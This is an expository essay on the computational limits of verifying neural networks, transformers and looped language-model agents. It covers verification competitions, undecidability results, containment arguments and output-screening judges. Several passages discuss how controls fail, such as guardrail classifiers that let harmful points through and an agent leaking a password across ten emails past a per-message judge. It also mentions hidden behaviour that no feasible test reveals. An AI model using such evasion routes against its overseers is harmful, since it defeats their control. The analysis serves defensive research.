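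Researchers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this usually lowers its accuracy. One set of classifiers in the competition was trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories, one network labelled 83.54% of the test images correctly. For 66.04% of the test images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's label was correct and would stay the same if every colour value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. A network trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 levels labelled only 57.19% correctly, with proofs for 35.49%. Widening the first network raised its accuracy to 85.37%, but the verifier, which had 1,000 seconds per image, ran out of time on 1,433 of the 10,000 images, up from 658.

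### Why no fast method is likely to work for all networks

A violation of a property is an input in the region that gives a forbidden output. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violation is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange showed in 2021 that the problem remains NP-complete even for very simple networks and properties. These results assume exact arithmetic, a fixed number of inputs, and a region and output bounds described by linear inequalities. The problem is in NP because, given a short list of the ReLUs that are on for a violation, a computer can quickly find such an input by solving linear inequalities.

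To show that the question is also as hard as any in NP, one can turn a logical formula into a network. Suppose the formula contains the clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Then

ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*)

is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network adds up one such term for each clause, so the sum is 0 exactly when the whole formula is true. A network's inputs can also be fractions, so a second output has to exclude these. For an input *x* between 0 and 1,

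ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1)

is the distance from *x* to the nearer of 0 and 1. The second output adds up these distances. Both outputs can be 0 at once exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also be a fast method for satisfiability.

The competition includes 100 networks built in a similar way from random formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. Formulas of this size are easy for ordinary SAT solvers too, so the result doesn't conflict with the theorem.

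*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that checking the property, which requires that no forbidden input exists, is coNP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the problem is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

### Rounded numbers and exponentials

Real chips use numbers with a limited number of bits. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that verification is PSPACE-hard for quantised networks, which store values in a few bits, when a formula about those bits describes the property. Henzinger and colleagues proved this in 2021. Rounding leaves only finitely many inputs, but it can make verification harder when the number of bits is part of the question and is written in digits, because a short text can then describe very long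 numbers. When the number of bits is fixed, as in a network compiled for a chip with eight-bit arithmetic, the problem is still in NP, as it is for Boolean circuits.

Exact arithmetic causes a different difficulty for networks that use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*), instead of ReLU. In the 1950s Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons and logical words such as "for all". He asked whether an algorithm could still decide every statement if the exponential function were allowed too, and nobody knows the answer. According to the lecture notes, verifying networks with functions such as sigmoid is equivalent to this problem, so nobody knows whether an algorithm can verify all such networks either.

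The trouble comes from borderline cases. Calculating two different numbers to enough digits shows that they differ, but no number of matching digits proves that two numbers are equal. If a property fails only when an output exactly equals its limit, a verifier might calculate forever. Allowing a small error avoids this. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* cites a proof that the question with an error tolerance is NP-complete for a wide class of functions that includes sigmoid. A real chip has no such borderline cases because it computes a rounded sigmoid with finitely many possible results.

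### Texts of any length

The results so far assume a fixed number of inputs. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can in principle process texts of any length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies whether a given transformer accepts at least one text, meaning that its output passes some test. With exact arithmetic and no limit on length, this question is undecidable in general.

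A text can record a Turing machine's entire run, step by step, until the machine halts. If a transformer can check such records and accepts only the correct ones, it accepts at least one text if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that decided, for every transformer, whether it accepts at least one text would therefore solve the halting problem. To check a record, the transformer must compare each step with the one before it, however long the steps are. A transformer that represents a token's position with a fixed number of bits cannot distinguish all positions, and its information about positions eventually repeats.

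When a transformer's numbers have a fixed number of bits, the question of whether it accepts at least one text becomes decidable, even for texts of any length, but *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* proves that it is NEXPTIME-hard. (NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the proofs can be exponentially long.) *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding this question, or whether two transformers accept the same texts, is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with an exponential amount of memory. No polynomial-time algorithm can exist for these questions, and this is proved, whereas the hardness of NP-complete questions is only believed.

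A small transformer can describe a very complicated set of texts. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that a finite-state machine that accepts the same texts may need a number of states that is doubly exponential in the transformer's size. For a size of 10, for example, 2 to the power of 2¹⁰ has 309 digits, which is far too many states for a checker that marks reachable states one by one.

The number format and the input length together determine which result applies. The following table gives the difficulty of finding out whether a forbidden input exists:

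| | Fixed input length | Any input length |
|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers | NP-complete with ReLU; decidability unknown with sigmoid | Undecidable for transformers in general |
| Fixed number of bits | NP-complete | Decidable for transformers, but EXPSPACE-complete |

A language model in use has a fixed number of bits and a maximum text length, so a single forward pass belongs in the lower left cell, and questions about it are decidable. But with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the number of possible texts of 2,048 tokens has more than 9,600 digits, far too many to check one by one. Because the problem is NP-complete, no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so verifiers need to exploit something about the network.

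### How far the tools have come

Since 2020 researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often a minute or two. A verifier can prove the property, provide an input that violates it, or return no answer. It gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 sets of instances in the main track. A year later there were 24 sets, with 3,373 instances in total. α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. But nearly a third of all instances involve very small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these. It solved 91% of the rest.

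Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved instances. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a violation and then tries bound propagation, without splitting into cases. Comparing it with the winner gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes, though the two tools differ in other ways too. SuperSimple found 1,007 violations, almost as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, so violations are clearly much easier to find than proofs.

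The best results vary greatly between sets, and not mainly with the size of the network:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Same label for similar sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 of 200 by α,β-CROWN |
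| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 36 of 45, all violations |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after pixel changes | 18 of 18 |

α,β-CROWN solved every VGGNet16 instance, even though VGGNet16 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers. Some VGGNet16 instances allow only one pixel to change, so most of the network's values hardly vary, whereas the transformer instances allow every pixel to change. Transformers also multiply computed values by each other and use exponentials, and straight lines enclose these operations less tightly than they enclose a ReLU. The transformer set also excludes every instance that a simple method could already prove. The shares in the table therefore don't show how often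 verification would succeed on typical questions.

### Who checks the verifiers?

Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer properties as proved. This may be true, but the competition provides little evidence for it, because the proposers had also removed the instances for which they could find a violation. A tool that always answered "the property holds" might therefore get full marks too. Ladner and colleagues point out that this set may not expose unsound tools. On two other sets, the organisers counted 10 of ACT's answers as wrong.

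The organisers can check a claimed violation by running the network on the input. They have no comparable check for a proof, so a claim that a property holds stands unless another tool finds a violation. NP and coNP differ in the same way. Running the network doesn't settle every claimed violation, because rounding can change the result close to a limit.

One set, SoundnessBench, contains deliberately hidden violations that the usual search methods miss. Even α,β-CROWN lost points on one of the set's 60 instances. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, as some SAT solvers already do.

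### The distance to language models

VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters. Qwen3-235B, the model that gave two birthplaces for Feynman, has about 1,700 times as many. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that formal methods such as range tracking still only work for small networks, though it predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) adopts techniques from large-model training for dividing a network among many GPUs. This helps when a network doesn't fit into one GPU's memory, but the number of cases still multiplies.

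*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies its verification method to GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method tries to prove that the model's top-rated next token stays the same if these numbers change slightly. Calculating precise bounds for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would take too much computation, so the method does this for the 20 highest-rated tokens and uses a cruder bound for the rest. In one test of 50 cases, half passed the precise check and failed only because of the cruder bound.

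This proof covers a complete language model, but the property it proves is modest. It concerns one next token after one text, within a small region around that text's embeddings. That region might not contain the embeddings of any other text, because changing a single word usually changes the embeddings considerably. Users care about what the model does with other texts, and a proof about those would have to cover a much larger region with no simple shape.

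### Which outputs are harmful?

A verifier needs an exact description of the permitted outputs, and some of the competition's networks have a natural one. One set of networks plans the output of power stations, and the property limits how far a plan can violate physical laws and line capacities. Another set estimates how many records a database query will return, and the estimate must not fall when the query becomes broader.

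For other networks, researchers have to prove a substitute for the property they want. One set contains networks that generate pictures of a car at a requested distance. The car should appear at that distance, but nobody has a formula for this. A second network therefore estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier proves that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. If both networks make the same mistake, the substitute property holds even though the picture is wrong.

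This problem is more serious for harmful text. The closest examples in the competition are two sentence classifiers. One recognises questions about whether a chatbot is human, which EU law requires the chatbot to answer honestly, and the other recognises medical queries. To define "all sentences with the same meaning", the proposers took a sentence, varied it with misspellings, changed words and rephrasings, and used an existing language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers. The region is the smallest box that contains all these lists. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

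α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found violations in the other 662. Neither result translates directly into a statement about sentences. A violation may be a point in the box that no sentence produces. A proof does not cover a rephrasing that falls outside the box. It also covers only the classifier's 4,000 parameters, and the much larger model that produces the numbers remains unverified. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical model of changes in wording and meaning.

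Engineers certify a medical device or an aircraft by defining a target, measuring how far the system deviates from it, and justifying a limit for the deviation. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) points out that alignment, the goal that an AI system reliably does what people intend, has no agreed target. Developers instead measure substitutes such as human ratings or how often a model refuses certain requests. The paper argues that calling a system "99% aligned" is therefore meaningless, and that further research will not supply the missing definition because human values cannot be fully formalised.

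Agarwal is right about the present situation but offers less support for the claim that it is permanent. A proof also doesn't require a complete definition of good behaviour, since one can prove narrower properties, such as that a power-grid controller never exceeds a line's capacity. The question is how much of what people mean by "harmful" such properties can cover. Language models add a further difficulty because one forward pass yields only scores for the next token, while whether an answer is harmful depends on many tokens together.

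### Estimates instead of proofs

When a proof isn't feasible, a tester can estimate how often a network fails. The formula for spot checks of a provider's outputs applies here too. If 3,000 random inputs produce no failure, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The network's size affects only how much computation each test takes.

Conformal prediction, a related method, bounds the error on the next input. Suppose a tester runs a network on 999 random inputs, measures the error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the next input comes from the same source, its error will be no larger than the 990th with a probability of at least 99%. According to Ladner and colleagues, two of the tools in the competition offer conformal prediction for networks too large for their other methods, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

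*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) combines an estimate with verification to examine guardrail classifiers, networks that screen prompts for a language model and block harmful ones. It uses examples of harmful prompts to define "harmful" as a region in the space of the classifier's internal numbers. For a classifier based on GPT-2, the regions were box-shaped, and the verifier found points inside them that the classifier would let through, without having to construct a prompt. A less strict version describes harmful prompts by a probability distribution and calculates how much of it the classifier blocks. This share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT, an older language model.

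These percentages depend heavily on the settings. With a more cautious threshold, BERT's result rose from 55% to 100%, but a classifier that blocked every prompt would also reach 100%. The percentages also describe a mathematical model of harmful prompts, and real harmful prompts may be distributed differently.

All such estimates assume that future inputs resemble the sample. Someone trying to misuse a system chooses prompts because they work, so a low average failure rate gives little protection. More testing cannot always solve this problem, because cryptographic techniques can hide behaviour in a network that no feasible test reveals.

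## What changes when the network runs in a loop?

A proof about one forward pass of a language model covers the scores for one token. A 500-token answer takes about 500 passes, and each pass reads the tokens that earlier passes produced. Some questions that are decidable for every straight-line program become undecidable for such a loop. Which questions become undecidable depends on how the loop ends and where it keeps its data.

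### Choosing a token and deciding to stop

A forward pass gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A token with score *s*ᵢ has the probability

*p*ᵢ = *e*^*s*ᵢ / (the sum of *e*^*s* over all tokens)

If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token. Sampling chooses at random according to the probabilities, so the second token would come up in about a quarter of runs. The software appends the chosen token to the text and starts another pass, repeating until it chooses a stop token or the text reaches the maximum length.

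An accelerator can run the same instructions in every pass, whichever token the software chooses. But the choice changes the text that later passes read, which affects what they compute, much as a branch affects what an ordinary program does next. If a model adding two long numbers writes "carry 1", its next passes will compute something different than if it had written "carry 0". Choosing the stop token ends the loop. These choices supply the data-dependent control flow that the compiled program lacks.

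### What a single pass can compute

A transformer has the same number of layers regardless of the text's length, and each layer can process all the tokens at once. Complexity theorists describe this kind of parallel computation with the class TC⁰, which contains the problems that Boolean circuits can solve with a constant number of layers and a polynomial number of gates. The gates can have any number of inputs, and some output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can count, add and multiply, but they cannot carry out a chain of dependent steps whose length grows with the input.

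In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier proof that one pass of a log-precision transformer can only answer questions in TC⁰. Log-precision means the number of bits in each value grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to number its positions.

Suppose a text lists swaps of five cups, one of which hides a ball. Following the ball one swap at a time is easy. But if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no log-precision transformer can find the ball's final position in one pass for lists of every length. A large enough network could handle every list of 100 swaps, so this result doesn't show that a particular model must fail on a particular list.

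The task becomes easy if the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, because each pass then needs only the latest position and the next swap. Researchers call such intermediate tokens a chain of thought.

### How much the intermediate tokens add

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what a transformer can do with different numbers of intermediate tokens, where *n* is the length of the input:

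| Intermediate tokens | Example for *n* = 1,000 | Questions the transformer can answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only questions in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | 10 | Only questions that need memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | 1,000 | All questions that a finite-state machine can answer, and some others, but none that need more than memory proportional to *n* |
| Polynomial in *n* | 1,000,000 (*n*²) | Exactly the questions in P |

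More tokens help a transformer in much the same way that more running time helps a Turing machine. The proof constructs a transformer that imitates a Turing machine by writing one token per step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up all the recorded moves to find the current square, then looks for the last token that recorded a write there. A thousand steps of the machine therefore take about a thousand tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can imitate a transformer that writes *t* tokens on an input of length *n*. This takes roughly *t*² + *n*² steps, because each new token may depend on all the earlier ones.

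The upper limits in the table hold for ordinary log-precision transformers, but the constructions need some idealisations. Attention must divide its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and give none to the rest, and each layer must be able to normalise a selected part of its data. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that the constructions don't show that training would find the required weights.

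Later work supports this general picture. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, while an unlimited chain lets them simulate any Turing machine. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that finite-precision transformers can also use intermediate tokens to solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise require more layers.

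### A Turing machine made of 29 prompts

These theorems are about transformers that could exist. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used an existing one, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights. The experiment imitated a universal Turing machine that has only 15 internal conditions and two tape symbols. Each condition has its own prompt. An external memory stores the prompts, the tape, the current position on the tape and the name of the next prompt. A small program then repeats three steps:

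1. Fetch the next prompt and insert the symbol at the current position.
2. Give the prompt to the model, which writes out the new symbol, the direction to move and the name of the following prompt.
3. Copy these into the memory, and stop if the next instruction is "halt".

Suppose the machine is in state A and position 42 holds a 0. The model outputs instructions to write 0 at position 42, increase the position by one, and use prompt B next. If position 42 held a 1, the instructions would be to leave the 1 in place, increase the position by one, and stay in state A.

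Schuurmans restricted the surrounding program to simple text matching and substitution, so that it could not do the computation by itself. With 15 conditions and two symbols there are 30 cases, but the symbol makes no difference in one condition, which leaves 29. The model gave the right response in all 29. However, the method didn't work with every model Schuurmans tried, and the prompts had to avoid "if-then-else" because the model could not handle it reliably.

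A table with 29 rows could replace the network in this system, so anyone who has the 29 responses knows how the network will respond to every input it can receive. But if the memory is unlimited, no algorithm can determine, for every initial tape, whether the system will halt. Even a perfect verifier for forward passes would not change that.

### The memory outside the network

Schuurmans also notes that a deterministic model that reads a text of limited length is only a finite-state machine, so the unlimited memory has to come from outside the model.

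*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) uses the text itself as the tape. The model reads two symbols at the front of the text, the software adds the model's output to the end, and the reading window moves forward by one symbol, so old symbols keep coming round again. Imitating the same universal machine this way takes 2,027 rules, and with a suitable prompt Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every one correctly. The method is extremely slow. On a text of 100 symbols, moving one square takes 200 iterations to the left and 980,400 to the right.

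All but 16 of the rules produce a single symbol, which replaces the one removed from the front of the text. The other 16 produce two symbols and so lengthen the text. Without these 16 rules, the system could never use more memory than its input occupies and would not be universal.

Schuurmans and colleagues describe their model as "unaided". Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, instead divide a looped system into three parts: the network, the rule for choosing a token, and a context manager that determines what the network reads next. They show that the context manager can matter more than the network. Some context managers replace older text with a short summary when the context window is full, which limits the system to a constant amount of working memory. Others circulate the text, adding one symbol for each one they remove, which provides memory proportional to the input. If the context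 manager can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete regardless of the network.

Cui and colleagues also object to many published claims that transformers are Turing-complete. The proofs often let the context window or the precision grow with the input, so they describe a family of models rather than a single deployable model. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) uses transformers with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision, but their context window must still grow with the amount of memory the Turing machine uses. Earlier proofs suggested that the window had to grow with the running time.

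In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved that a single fixed-precision transformer that can read texts of any length cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. Like other fixed-precision transformers, it cannot tell all positions apart, and very small attention weights round to zero.

Unlimited precision doesn't remove the difficulty entirely. Qiao and colleagues show that changing one token, other than the last, in a text of *n* tokens changes the scores of a transformer with *L* layers by at most

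*C* · (ln *n*)^(*L*−1) / *n*

where *C* depends on the transformer. For two layers and *C* = 1, this is about 0.007 for a thousand tokens and 0.000014 for a million. If the correct answer depends on that one token, the right and wrong answers will have almost the same score. The idealised attention in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction can ignore irrelevant tokens completely, so this dilution does not affect it and the two results are compatible.

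### What a limit on tokens restores

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model is not guaranteed to produce its stop token. Only the maximum length guarantees that the loop ends.

With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the loop is equivalent to a straight-line program of 1,000 passes, so all its semantic properties are decidable.

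Deciding them could still take an impossible amount of computation. With a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ tokens, or 131,072, there are 2^17,000 texts of 1,000 tokens, a number with 5,118 digits. This matters for claims about every prompt of that length. Predicting the answer to one known prompt with greedy decoding only requires running the model, because there is only one possible answer.

The methods that verify a single pass without trying every input are also harder to apply to the loop. A verifier can enclose the scores in a range, but each step selects a single token, and a tiny change in the scores can change which one. If the verifier cannot rule out either of two tokens at each of 1,000 positions, it may have to follow 2^1,000 different texts.

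The limit also cuts off some correct answers. A model that writes the ball's position after each of 1,200 swaps would run out of tokens before it finished.

### Random choices

Sampling changes what it makes sense to ask. The formula for the probabilities never gives exactly zero, so in exact arithmetic every text up to the maximum length is a possible answer to every prompt. "Could the model ever write this?" then has the same answer for every model and every text. A more useful question is how probable the text is. (In practice, rounding produces some zeros, and many systems only sample from the most probable tokens.)

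The probability of one text is easy to calculate by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If a text has 1,000 tokens and each has a probability of 99%, the whole text has a probability of about 1 in 23,000. Even if somebody could define which texts are harmful, the probability of a harmful answer would be much harder to calculate, because this means adding up the probabilities of all those texts. Testers therefore estimate it from repeated runs, which can easily miss rare answers. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer once in a million runs, a service that receives it 100 million times would still give about 100 harmful answers.

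Sampling can make halting easier to guarantee. If the stop token has a probability of at least 0.1% whatever the text so far, the probability that the answer continues beyond *k* tokens is at most 0.999^*k*, which is about 0.005% for 10,000 tokens. The loop will therefore stop eventually with probability 1, even without a maximum length. Greedy decoding doesn't have this guarantee, because a model can repeat the same sentence forever if the stop token is never the most probable one.

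Randomness does not remove undecidability. A deterministic program is a random one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so no algorithm can calculate the probability of halting for every loop with unlimited memory. Randomness can make a long computation less reliable. Qiao and colleagues observe that very long inputs lead to low-confidence results. When the right and wrong tokens have almost equal scores, sampling picks the wrong one nearly as often as the right one.

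### Agents

An agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions, such as searching the web, editing a file, running code or sending a message to another agent. The program carries out each action and adds the result to the model's next input. NVIDIA markets its Groq 3 LPX for agents, which it describes as cycling through inference, retrieval and tool use.

Capping the length of each answer does not limit how many times this outer loop runs. Melo and colleagues note that a model that always halts can be part of an agent that may never halt. For example, an agent that must edit a program until it passes a set of tests might alternate between the same two wrong versions forever, even though every call to the model ends.

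An agent can also do things that its model cannot. Qiao and colleagues proved that one can combine fixed-precision transformers, a memory and some simple tools into an agent that imitates any given Turing machine on inputs of any length. The fixed-precision transformers they studied cannot do this alone.

Much of what determines an agent's behaviour is outside the chip. A note it saved to a file yesterday may change what it does today, and someone who analyses only the weights and the compiled program will not have that note. Other information, such as a website's reply tomorrow, does not exist yet. This missing information would prevent exact prediction even for an agent that stopped after three steps, so it is a separate problem from undecidability. When several agents work together, each one's messages become part of the others' inputs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported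 in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages in a single evaluation.

### Can fixed interfaces make the outer loop analysable?

The outer loop is ordinary software, so engineers can limit the number of steps, log every action, and give the agent a fixed list of permitted actions. How much these measures help depends on the property the engineers want to guarantee.

A step limit guarantees halting if it covers the whole system. A separate limit for each agent may not be enough. If every agent starts two others, there will be over a million agents after 20 generations, and the number can keep growing even though each agent stops on time. A single step counter shared by all agents prevents this, provided each step also has a time limit.

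A fixed interface can guarantee that an agent stays within set limits. Suppose an agent can draft a payment, ask a person to approve it, and send it, and the interface refuses to send any payment that nobody has approved. To check this interface, a tool can assume that the model might output anything, find every state the interface can reach, and confirm that none leads to an unapproved payment. This is easy because the interface is small. The proof holds for any network, regardless of its size or training, as long as the agent has no other way to send money.

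The same approach works for any rule that a specific action would break, if the interface can recognise that action and block it before it happens. Examples are a spending limit, a ban on opening certain folders, and a maximum of five emails a day. This approach can't guarantee that the agent will finish its task, because blocking bad actions doesn't make the agent take the useful ones. It also can't guarantee that the person who approves a payment understands it, since the agent may have described it misleadingly.

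Melo and colleagues suggest running a judge program on every output and replacing each rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. If the model and the judge always halt, the judge will accept every final output. They concede that the main difficulty is writing the judge. Even a good judge can miss harm that is spread over several actions. If an agent sends a password one character at a time in ten emails, a judge that checks each email separately may accept all ten.

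After a run, an auditor can repeat every pass and find where something went wrong if the log contains the model's inputs, the tools' replies and the random numbers, and the hardware gives the same bits every time. But the log does not show what the next run will do, and finding a bad payment in it does not reverse the payment.

A tool that runs code makes these guarantees much weaker. "Run this program" may be a single item on the list of permitted actions, but it lets the agent run any program it can write. The interface can still limit the program to ten seconds and one folder, but no general method can predict what every such program will write there much faster than by running it.

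## Do undecidability theorems show that AI cannot be verified?

An agent that can write and run any program is subject to the limits that Turing and Rice proved for programs in general. Several papers conclude that nobody can contain a sufficiently advanced AI system or certify it as safe. Whether this conclusion is right depends on which systems the proofs cover, how much memory and time those systems have, and what counts as verification.

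### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) discusses a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. The machine runs a program *R* on an input *D*, a description of the state of the world, and acts on the result. A controller contains the machine if it blocks *R* whenever running *R* on *D* would harm people, and lets *R* run otherwise. Such a controller needs a tester that can always determine whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.

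To prove that no such tester exists, they describe a program called HaltHarm. It takes a Turing machine *T* and an input *I*, and has two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Harm people.

Running *T* harms nobody, because a Turing machine only writes on its own tape. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when *T* halts on *I*, so a tester for harm would solve the halting problem.

This rules out a single tester that works for all programs. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate a universal Turing machine, that its inputs include everything such a machine can run, and that its language contains an operation that harms people. They think a machine needs this kind of generality to help with epidemics or climate change.

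A single machine can be as hard to predict as all programs together, as with an interpreter whose inputs are themselves programs. But being able to run every program does not by itself make a machine this hard to predict. Suppose a machine runs the programs it receives in a sealed-off part with no access to the harmful operation, and never uses that operation elsewhere. It is still universal, yet it is easy to prove that it never does harm. A laptop that controls an industrial robot meets all the argument's assumptions, so the argument has little to do with intelligence. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. If that conclusion is supposed to cover every question about a system's behaviour, the sealed-off machine is a counterexample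 to it too.

The definition of containment is also strict. A controller that blocks every program prevents all harm, but it fails the definition because it also blocks harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that a practical controller will, at best, have a small but positive error rate. If the controller is sound, however, it will err only by blocking harmless programs.

HaltHarm also shows that a controller doesn't always have to predict what a program will do. The controller could let the program run and stop it just before step 2, whether or not *T* ever halts. This works because the controller can recognise the forbidden operation, just as a payment interface can recognise and refuse an unapproved payment. The proof labels that operation, but in practice an order for laboratory chemicals may look the same whether the buyer wants to make medicine or poison. Recognising harm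 would be just as difficult if every program were sure to halt.

### Which properties does Rice's theorem cover?

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary machine is superintelligent. They argue that Rice's theorem makes every non-trivial property of Turing machines undecidable, but they overlook that the theorem covers only semantic properties.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) makes this objection and argues that intelligence may not be a semantic property either. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would probably have thought it less intelligent, even if the answers had been equally good. A program's speed is not part of the function it computes, so if intelligence requires speed, Rice's theorem alone can't show that intelligence is undecidable. The same applies to any other non-trivial property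 that requires a program to stay within a time or memory limit.

Fox acknowledges that such properties may still be undecidable. His proof of this has a gap, because it assumes that separate testers for each machine size could be combined into one tester for all sizes, but a simpler example proves the same point. Suppose a program has a certain property if it returns 0 on every input and its text has an even number of characters. This property is not semantic, since two programs of different lengths can compute the same function. But adding a space to a program of odd length makes the length even without changing what the program computes, so a tester for the property could also determine whether any given program always returns 0. That question is undecidable even for programs that must run fast, so requiring speed doesn't necessarily help.

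Fox's point about Rice's theorem also leaves the theorem about harm intact, because Alfonseca and colleagues prove that one directly from the halting problem.

A more useful reply is that a developer needs to verify only one system, and can choose one that is easy to analyse. That freedom helps most when a verified system can do the job as well as an unverified one. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that it can, because formal verification has only worked for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. They may be right about the network at the centre of a general-purpose system. But the program around the network, which controls what actions the network can take, can be as restricted as train-scheduling software.

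### Systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues also start from undecidability but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They assume there is a judge, a program that receives an AI system's input and output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it is not. A system is aligned, in their sense, if the judge accepts its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary system is aligned. But developers could start with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it.

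*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, mainly requires that the system always halts. The 2024 preprint states the argument more cautiously, saying that halting makes alignment decidable but does not guarantee that the system is aligned.

For inputs of a fixed size, halting does make alignment decidable, because a computer can run the system and the judge on every input. Melo and colleagues regard about 2⁸⁰ steps as a reasonable limit for such a check. A billion computers that each tried a billion inputs a second would need two weeks to try 2⁸⁰ inputs. But 80 bits hold only ten one-byte characters, and adding an eleventh would increase the time to almost ten years.

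The claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable is false when inputs can be any size. Suppose the judge accepts only the output 0. A system is then aligned if it returns 0 on every input, and whether it does so is undecidable even for LOOP programs, which always halt. Guaranteed halting does make it possible to check any single answer by running the system and then the judge.

Melo and colleagues propose having the judge screen every output and replace rejected ones with an approved default. This requires no proof about the network, which can be any size as long as it halts. As a simple example, they take a network that estimates how likely it is that a picture shows a cat, and a final step forces the estimate to lie between 0 and 1. The estimate is always in that range, but the network can still call a dog a cat with a confidence of 1.

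To make sure an agent stops, Melo and colleagues suggest either a step counter or a penalty for running too long that exceeds any reward the agent could earn. The counter is much more reliable, because the penalty works only if training has produced an agent that acts to avoid it. Melo and colleagues would also like the agent to have so few final states, perhaps 32, that human specialists can examine each one.

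### What the judge must already know

The judge needs a default output that is acceptable for every input. A chatbot can usually reply that it can't help. A self-driving car has no such default, because braking is safe on an empty road but dangerous just in front of a lorry. Someone has to work out a safe default for each situation the car might meet, which may be most of the difficulty of driving safely.

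The judge also needs information about what an output will lead to. A judge for a system that prescribes medicine can easily enforce a maximum dose. But to check whether a dose is safe for a particular patient, it would need the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines, and some information about how the body responds to the drug.

If the output is itself a program, the judge can face an undecidable problem. Suppose it must accept programs that never delete a user's files on any input, and reject all others. No judge that always halts can do this correctly for every program. It can reject every program it can't prove harmless, or it can run the programs somewhere without access to the files. Either way, the system loses some useful outputs.

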